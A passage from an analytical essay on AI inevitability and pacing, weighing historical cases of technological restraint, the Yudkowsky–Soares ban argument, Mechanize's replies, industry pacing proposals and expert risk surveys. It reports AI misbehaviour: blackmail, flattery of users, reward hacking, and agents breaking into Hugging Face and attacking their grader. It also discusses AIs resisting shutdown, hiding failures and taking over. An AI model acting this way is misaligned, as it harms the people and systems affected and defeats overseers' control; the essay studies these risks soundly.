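Much of their evidence is about inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point to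 civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and a professional army, although the Aztecs' ancestors had been out of contact with Europe for over 10,000 years. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which people find once they have the tools.

Barnett and colleagues argue that bans fail when a technology offers a large and quick advantage. Britain couldn't keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century, and the American government couldn't contain strong encryption in the 1990s. Human cloning and nuclear power look like counterexamples. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little, and that a country can easily give up nuclear power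 because coal and gas do much the same job. They think nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

They also argue that the form AI will take is fixed. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in each room they clean, while a company with a thousand cleaning robots can clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there. If the same is true of most jobs, firms that use AI to assist workers will lose to firms that use it to replace them.

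### What simultaneous invention shows

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Bell had never lived, people would have had telephones at about the same time. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, reasons that if inventions converge like this, replaying history would produce the same inventions in much the same order. The example of Hall and Héroult, who independently invented the same process for smelting aluminium, suggests that one inventor's refusal would have changed little. But nobody was trying to stop them, so it isn't evidence about what would have happened if every industrial country had forbidden the process. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented but didn't.

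Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. This shows that people moved quickly when they wanted to. The supply of computing power limits how early a model can be trained, but not how late. That supply also depends on decisions about chip factories, exports and electricity, so governments can influence it.

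The best-known reply to the essay is *Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago. He co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds AI to work for individual users, so he too has a commercial interest in the answer. Mechanize lists the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations all developed, but Drago argues that it is a poor example. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people could have pushed the carts, and that the Incas had llamas. His other example is an astronomical calculator that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC, after which nobody made anything as complex until the fourteenth century.

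Mechanize could say that these societies would eventually have developed the technology. Drago objects that this claim can't be tested, because any technology missing today might still appear later. He is right, although an untestable claim can still be true. The bigger problem is that a prediction with no date does little to help a government decide what to do in the next twenty years.

Drago also accuses Mechanize of changing its claim. Mechanize's essay begins with a claim about technology in general and ends with one about technologies that offer an overwhelming advantage. If people decide afterwards which advantages were overwhelming, the theory can never be proved wrong, because they can say that any technology nobody built didn't offer enough of an advantage. To test the theory fairly, people have to judge the incentive to build a technology by what was known at the time.

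### Competition as the mechanism

The example of the wheel supports Drago's argument less than it first appears to. The Aztecs could do without the wheel for centuries because no one nearby had it. Cortés and his local allies took the Aztec capital within two years of his landing. The Spanish won for many reasons, including smallpox, and wheels were not a major one. But a society in contact with better-armed rivals has fewer choices than an isolated one.

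The political scientist Allan Dafoe made this the centre of his theory. In a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, he pointed out that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as an insult, and he sorted the views it covered. One is that people build their politics into technology, as when planners gave Paris wide, straight boulevards partly to help cavalry suppress riots. Another is that technology gains momentum, so it is hard for a city built around cars to go back. A third is that history is mainly a series of unintended consequences. Dafoe's own contribution was to explain why technology can seem to have a direction.

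In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described military and economic competition as the mechanism that pushes groups to adopt new technology. Any group may ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to copy that group or lose resources to it. This explains why historians who study a single invention see people making choices, while those who study whole centuries see trends that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both groups of historians are describing something real.

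Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers brought gun-making under central control in the seventeenth century and kept a society led by samurai for more than 200 years. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon and demanded trade. Within about 15 years the Tokugawa government had fallen, and Japan then began to industrialise rapidly. Dafoe goes too far when he says the Japanese forgot how to make guns. The historian David Howell has shown that villagers kept large numbers of them, mainly to scare animals away from crops. But Japanese weapons did fall far behind, and foreign power ended the Tokugawa system.

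A determinist can read this story as proof that restraint eventually fails, but the failure took two centuries, and someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone could welcome a delay that long. Japan had that much time because it was an island whose strongest rivals were far away. No country is that isolated from AI, so a comparable delay would require most major powers to hold back together. Whether they could depends on today's rivalries.

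Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined and that the world has much more of a common culture than it did 300 years ago. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, goes further, arguing that although humanity isn't yet good at acting as a group, it is getting better, and that a civilisation able to form shared intentions could choose which technologies to build. There is some evidence of improvement. In 1519 the world's rulers had no institution through which they could have agreed on anything, whereas in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the agreement. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals at a tolerable price, and the trend Kulveit describes could stall or reverse. His argument is a good reason not to treat all of history as a forecast, but it doesn't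 show that humanity will be able to coordinate before superintelligence arrives.

### Whether a few years matter

The economist Noah Smith thinks that slowing AI down is possible but mostly pointless. In a November 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, he says that sufficiently frightened governments could probably slow AI's progress but could never stop it completely. He concludes that if AI can improve itself explosively past some level of ability, it will eventually reach that level. Halving the pace might only delay the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030.

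The arithmetic is simple. If the explosion is *T* years away at today's pace, then slowing to a fraction *f* of that pace adds

*T* × (1/*f* − 1)

years. Halving the pace of something five years away adds five years. Slowing to a quarter adds 15, and slowing to a tenth adds 45. So the small delay in Smith's example comes partly from his choice of a half. The formula does reveal an awkward fact for supporters of pacing, though. The sooner they expect an explosion, the less time a given slowdown buys, so those who fear it most urgently get the least.

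Whether five years is a small gain depends on how much research reduces the risk in that time. In Bostrom's model, if research reduces a 50% risk of catastrophe at a rate of *k* = 0.1 a year, five more years bring it down to about 30%. With eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion fewer expected deaths. Smith would reply that *k* is close to zero for this kind of danger, because he expects an intelligence explosion to immediately outpace human alignment research and the AI to settle its own alignment. He may be right, but then his case against pacing depends on what research can achieve, and hardly at all on inevitability.

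### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people dismissed slowing down too quickly. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts from the idea that people who fear a dangerous machine could try not to build it. It lists technologies that people have restrained, including nuclear power, human cloning and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. The list shows that restraint sometimes happens, but people wanted some of these technologies much more than others.

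The incentive to build supersonic airliners was one of the weakest. Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but Britain and France built only 20 of them, including prototypes, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. Without them, each long journey takes a few hours more. In 2025, more than 50 years after the ban, President Trump ordered regulators to lift it. Much of the restraint in those years came from weak demand, because Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet and most airlines wouldn't have wanted it anyway.

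Nuclear power was more valuable, and giving it up did more harm. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. Fear after Three Mile Island was one reason, though rising construction costs and slower growth in demand had already led to many cancellations. France kept building reactors and came to get most of its electricity from them. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, so the reactors that America never built would probably have prevented many more. When Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident of 2011, coal plants replaced much of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this led to roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year.

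This case is more useful to supporters of acceleration than to determinists, because it shows that frightened democracies can hold back a valuable technology for decades and that they may be wrong to do so. Barnett and colleagues are right that substitutes made the choice easier, but the substitute that countries accepted was a poor one because it kills more people.

Grace's list also includes vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. After some children in a trial developed rheumatic fever, an American rule blocked work on these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Such a vaccine would have been hugely valuable to humanity, and it had no substitute. But most of the victims lived in poor countries, so companies had little to gain by fighting the rule. Developers overcome restraint when they have enough to gain themselves, and their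 gain can be much smaller than the benefit to everyone else.

The restraint on human cloning has lasted longer than many people expected. Scottish scientists produced the sheep Dolly in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Many countries prohibit human cloning. The United States has no federal statute against it, but American clinics haven't openly tried it. The loss from forgoing it has been small so far, and has fallen mainly on infertile couples who might have wanted a genetically related child. The incentive to clone people is also modest, as Mechanize says. A ruthless government could clone its most brilliant physicist, but it would have to wait 25 years for the clone to grow up and train, and the clone might not be interested in physics.

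Parents have a stronger reason to want embryo editing, which could spare their children a serious disease, although they can often avoid the disease by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists said it would be irresponsible to use editing to make babies until they understood the risks. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered to resist HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and no one else has publicly claimed to have done the same. But the pressure to edit embryos seems to be growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study the technique.

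Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, is the best precedent for pausing a technology that scientists badly wanted. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments, for fear of creating dangerous bacteria. The pause seems to have held. It ended about seven months later, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The federal government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the feared accidents didn't happen. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the episode as a mistake.

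The rules also affected how the technology developed. By 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team working with human genetic material needed such a secure laboratory that it travelled to a British military site at Porton Down. Genentech, a new company, used DNA that chemists had assembled from scratch, which the rules didn't restrict in the same way, and it made the insulin first. Diabetics had the product by 1982. The precautions barely changed when the insulin arrived, but they influenced how it was made and who succeeded first, as we should expect if a technology's timing and form are separate questions.

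The history of biological weapons shows that a great power can secretly break a ban. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

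Yet the United States has kept to its decision for over fifty years and has lost little by it. Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons for a country that already had nuclear ones. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but reached the opposite conclusion, partly because they suspected the Americans of cheating. So the treaty worked where governments had little incentive to build the weapons, but it didn't stop one that believed its incentive was strong. The world survived that failure because the Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage from cheating, and nobody can assume the same would be true of superintelligence.

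Nuclear weapons, Mechanize's own test case, only partly support the argument. The United States built the bomb within a few years of learning that it was possible, and the Soviet Union followed four years later, which supports the view that great powers won't pass up an overwhelming military advantage. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are still only nine. Sweden abandoned its programme, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Inspections, alliances and pressure from the superpowers persuaded many governments to do without a weapon that has no substitute. But these methods limited the bomb's spread after somebody had built it, and similar success with superintelligence would come too late if the main danger comes with the first one.

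### What AI shares with the cases that held

As with genetic engineering in 1974, a small number of organisations do the most advanced AI work, and many leading experts are worried about it. Training a frontier model also takes a great many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to detect than growing anthrax, which a biologist can do in an ordinary building. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons, whose builders need enriched uranium or plutonium. The resemblance will weaken if researchers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

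Compared with technologies that people have held back before, the biggest obstacle to restraining AI is the incentive to build it. A cloned child would take decades to become useful, but a company can sell a better model within weeks of finishing it. The biologists of 1974 gave up some months of experiments, and most of them had no shareholders. Nobody has maintained a long, worldwide halt on a technology that promised its builders so much so soon. Grace's list supports a pause of months or a few years on a technology people badly want, but its cases of permanent bans mostly involve technologies people didn't want very much.

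Two things could make the incentive weaker than it looks. The first is that narrower tools could substitute for superintelligence. Drago proposes building powerful AI for narrow purposes, like AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. If such tools could deliver most of the medicines, a country that gave up superintelligence would lose much less, just as a country without nuclear reactors could still generate electricity in other ways. Dafoe sees the appeal, since engineers could in principle have invented the seat belt before the car and saved many lives. But redirecting technology requires identifying two workable paths that others have missed and then predicting where each will lead, and he thinks both steps are very hard. General systems may also turn out to be better than narrow ones at everything.

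A government that clones people or edits embryos also runs little risk itself, whereas if a superintelligence escaped control, the country that built it would suffer along with everyone else. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Grace argued that AI is therefore not an arms race, because the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but everyone might lose a race to build something uncontrollable. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back. That may not be enough to stop it, since the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for years after it killed Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk.

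The historical record doesn't support the claim that nobody can change when a technology arrives or what form it takes. It gives more support to the claim that somebody will eventually build anything that brings large, quick rewards. Barnett and colleagues largely accept that timing can change, conceding that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology they can't forgo.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

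Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. But if people can hasten automation, its timing isn't fixed. If Mechanize can bring cures for disease forward by a year, other people can delay them by a year, so what those people do matters. If Mechanize can't change the timing, working there saves no lives. The company can still reasonably defend its work by arguing, as the essay also does, that automation will do more good than harm, but it has to make that case without relying on the claim that automation is inevitable.

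It is also open to dispute, even within the company. Drago points out that in 2025 Barnett estimated a one in three chance that human wages would fall below what people need to survive within the next 20 years. Barnett expects welfare payments, investments and charity to support people instead, and thinks most would live far better than they do today. Drago doubts that the powerful would keep paying for people they no longer needed. If Barnett's estimate is even roughly right, the years available for organising that support are very valuable.

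Drago adds that people who believe a future is inevitable don't need to recruit for it. Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history, yet he wrote a pamphlet to start one. The argument is slightly unfair, because an investor can be sure that somebody will build a railway and still want to own it or have it finished sooner. Recruiting is a problem only for someone who also says that individual choices make no difference.

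For most workers the difference may well be small. A company that loses one ordinary programmer hires another. But Meta reportedly offered more than a billion dollars to a single researcher, which it probably would not have done if anyone else could have done the same work. Small effects can also matter when the stakes are this large. By the reasoning of the previous section, building a safe superintelligence one day sooner could save 170,000 people, and building an unsafe one a day sooner would take a day of life from everyone on Earth.

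Suppose, though, that a replacement really would do exactly the same work. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams considered a harder case. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, it will go to someone who will do the work with much more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should accept, and a careful researcher could use the same reasoning to join an AI company. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. Even if only results matter, the argument supports taking the job to do it slowly, not to speed things up.

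Not everyone who runs these companies still believes that advanced AI is inevitable. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a post urging the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is coming regardless and that the only question is how to build it safely. Common Dreams reports that he also called on the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the post but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so.

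Wang could answer that Meta can't change the industry's course by stopping alone. That may be true, but it assumes Meta's competitors would continue, so a company that makes this argument should say what it would do if its competitors agreed to stop too.

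## The argument for slowing down or stopping

Supporters of restraint disagree about how far it should go. Some want a worldwide ban on superintelligence for the foreseeable future. Others want a ban that would end once the public wants superintelligence and scientists agree that it is safe. Many people inside the AI companies want to keep building, but slowly enough to check the results. Someone can reject a ban and still want a slower pace, so objections to one don't necessarily apply to the other.

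### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "It" in the title refers to a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, responds only to what the model does, so a model can come out of training with any motive that produced the right behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants and gave humans a taste for sugar because it was a good source of energy. Humans later invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

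Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, dispute this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They also argue that full automation is inevitable. They say evolution could change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They think training is more like an upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a good reply to the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't show that developers get what they want. Children also learn what they can get away with, and Christiano's examples of cheating suggest that AI models do too.

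Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's motives will end up far from anything people would choose, and that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". As evidence they cite Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare, and that they are human rather than alien, noting that Hitler was a real person. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent people should accept AIs of similar moral character.

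An AI with humanlike motives can still be dangerous if its goals are incompatible with everyone else's and it is powerful enough to achieve them. Few people would want a superintelligent person with a dictator's temperament, for example. But the risk is smaller if training mostly produces humanlike motives, because many of the AIs that companies might build would then be tolerable, whereas hardly any would be if training produced nearly random motives.

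Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so an AI with its own goals would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from changing it or switching it off, even if it didn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win a conflict with people, so engineers would have to get its goals right while it is still weak. Their methods would have to work the first time, because they can't be tested beforehand on a system strong enough to win.

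Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line between weak and unstoppable systems. Nobody can simply switch Microsoft off, they argue, yet Microsoft can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can notice failures and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about enslaved dragons that, however slowly they grow up, will turn on their owners together once they mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has any data on dragons. But the story raises a serious concern, because if a system understands that it would lose a fight, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once it could win. Gradual progress helps when failures appear early, but it helps much less when a system has a reason to hide them.

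If a reader gives each of the three steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three are right is 51%. An overall chance of 95% would require each step to be more than 98% likely, and the disputes over them are too unsettled to justify that much confidence. But a reader who gives each step only 40% still gets about 6%, which is a high risk of human extinction. Bostrom's reply that everyone alive will die anyway is compatible with all three steps.

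### Parables and predictions

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, mainly object that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Nearly every chapter of the book is a story or opens with one, and one of its three parts is entirely about a fictional AI named Sable. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easy it would be to make chatbots friendly, and that they explain every new finding afterwards as something their theory always allowed. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without evidence.

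Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness shows little about what else is going on inside it, because companies trained it repeatedly until it said friendly things. They also argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not. We can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go, and a beginner can predict losing to a chess engine without knowing which moves it will make.

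This explains how someone could foresee an outcome without foreseeing the route, but people are sure about ice and chess because they have seen a lot of ice melt and many beginners lose, and nobody has seen a superintelligence do anything. The biscuit example has the opposite weakness, because people trust colleagues partly from knowing what humans are like, and no one rewarded the colleague millions of times for appearing generous.

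Events since the essay appeared in November 2025 have given both sides a little support. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were intent on solving a benchmark and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Nobody had asked for the attack, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect roughly this kind of behavior. But Barnett and colleagues had listed reward hacking, or scoring well by illegitimate means, among the risks they take seriously, so they can treat the attack as an example of it. The incident is evidence against the view that training reliably works, but much weaker evidence about whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 95%.

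Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an international treaty that would stop advanced AI development everywhere. They suggest monitoring anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, about as many as a single server holds, and making it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI techniques. If a country built a dangerous data centre anyway, they think other countries should be prepared to destroy it. These measures would be far too extreme for a 1% risk of a bad decade, but they follow fairly naturally if extinction is nearly certain. The case for them therefore depends largely on whether the three steps deserve that much confidence.

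### A ban with conditions for ending it

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much easier to sign. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. A person could sign without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, for example because they thought there was a 3% chance it would, or because they mainly feared its effects on jobs and democracy.

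Its brevity leaves several questions open. Nobody has said what share of scientists makes a consensus, which sciences count, or whether the public means Americans, everyone on Earth or the citizens of whichever country wants to go ahead. It is also hard to see how scientists could agree on the safety of something nobody has built. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few volunteers first, but there may be no equivalent small trial for a system that could escape control.

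The prohibition could therefore be a long pause or a permanent ban, depending on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Mechanize disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this question. If the lessons carry over, researchers could build up a convincing case and the prohibition could end. If they don't, no study of weaker systems could satisfy the first condition.

The second condition would keep the prohibition in place until the public wanted superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. This addresses much of the complaint about consent in Häggström's reply to Bostrom. It also lets a healthy majority refuse a technology that might have saved a dying minority, a drawback that supporters of the statement should admit.

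### Asking for brakes

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The number of signers later passed 1,300. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked only for preparation, though press reports often described the letter as a call to slow down. The signers want the means to slow AI research but leave open when anyone should use them.

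This let people who disagree sign together. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the tools won't become excessive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing them voluntarily. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

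Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that usually campaigns for faster innovation. They are uncertain about much of this but still want the government to prepare, starting with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Creating the option to slow down would take resources even if it were never used, and a government might use it for bad reasons, but they are asking for far less than a ban.

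The signers write that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An employee who believes this could keep building AI while wanting everybody to slow down, because they think resigning would achieve nothing.

### Amodei's change of mind

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted AI regulated like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models. He thought harsher measures might become necessary but didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them. In September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

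Amodei gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. They hit targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

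He proposes three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, this would need an exemption from competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

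Training would continue throughout. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time for signs of deception was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

Amodei keeps building AI because he thinks a careful company at the front can change how its rivals behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He also wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he expects enormous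 medical benefits. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leader and that leading speeds up everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence to improve the standards of the race, and he thinks even Anthropic's own standards are woefully inadequate. The example about recruits is good evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices. To justify the strategy, Amodei would also have to show that this copying does more good than the extra speed does harm, which is much harder to measure.

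In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although a full pause was the most ambitious level of his September plan for China. He may mean only that no one should pause alone or soon. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Other supporters of a slowdown want much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. The group expects that making the risk very small will take many years. If China refused to join, the group would want research to resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. The group's milder proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is a 15% cap that would move computing power from capability research to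 safety work and customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by only about a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

The word "pacing" can cover all of this. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) supports the idea but says no one knows what it means. As a result, it argues, opponents attack proposals nobody has made, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

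### Pacing for accelerationists, and the question of motive

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) tries to win over accelerationists by adapting a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Soldiers use the original to mean that moving steadily is faster than rushing and fumbling.

The history of medicine offers some support for the idea that caution can bring a technology's benefits sooner. In 1999 an American teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in which researchers had broken safety rules. Regulators halted trials, investors left, and the field took many years to recover. More care in 1999 might well have brought patients their treatments sooner. An accelerationist who expects a similar accident with AI, followed by panicked legislation, therefore has reason to want somewhat slower development now. But this argument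 supports only enough caution to avoid a backlash, and avoiding a disaster may require more.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI and has long worked on building it, distrusts the campaign. He thinks Yudkowsky's thesis is extremely wrong, but he grants that the industry is proceeding without enough care. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) argues that sincere worry has become "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. He thinks people build flattering stories about themselves to hide conflicts between their own interests and everyone else's, and then believe those stories, so he doesn't regard Amodei as a simple liar.

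Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing everyone down. It is near the front and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a limit on everyone's speed could protect its position. The New Indian Express cites economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Such motives are a good reason to read the details of each proposal closely. Evaluators inside Anthropic restrict Anthropic first, while limits on chip sales to China restrict only its competitors. But these motives don't show whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger.

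### What informed people think the odds are

Experts give much lower figures in surveys than Yudkowsky and Soares do. AI Impacts, the group Grace founded, ran the largest survey, the one Henry cites, in October 2023. It contacted people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% replied. For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute paid specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions, to debate one another and revise their estimates from June to October 2022.

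| Survey | Who answered | Chance they were asked to estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
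| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Specialists | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The 10% figure is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different researchers answered each version, and mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The averages were between 14% and 19%, higher than the medians, because a minority gave very large numbers. The tournament also set a stricter test, counting an outcome as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

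In one of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which is a reason to trust the low estimates of danger less, though it doesn't show how much higher they should be. Both surveys also took place years before agents broke into Hugging Face.

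Individual estimates vary even more, partly because people are estimating different things. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin). In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction.

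Amodei now complains that people treat the risk like a roll of "grim cosmic dice", when its size depends on what developers and governments do. This makes a low estimate harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 40% without restraint and 4% with it, and is 90% sure that governments will act in time. Her answer to a survey is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%.

A supporter of acceleration might quote that as a moderate number, but she reached it by assuming that the accelerationists would lose.

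### What the public wants

Two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. That June, Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

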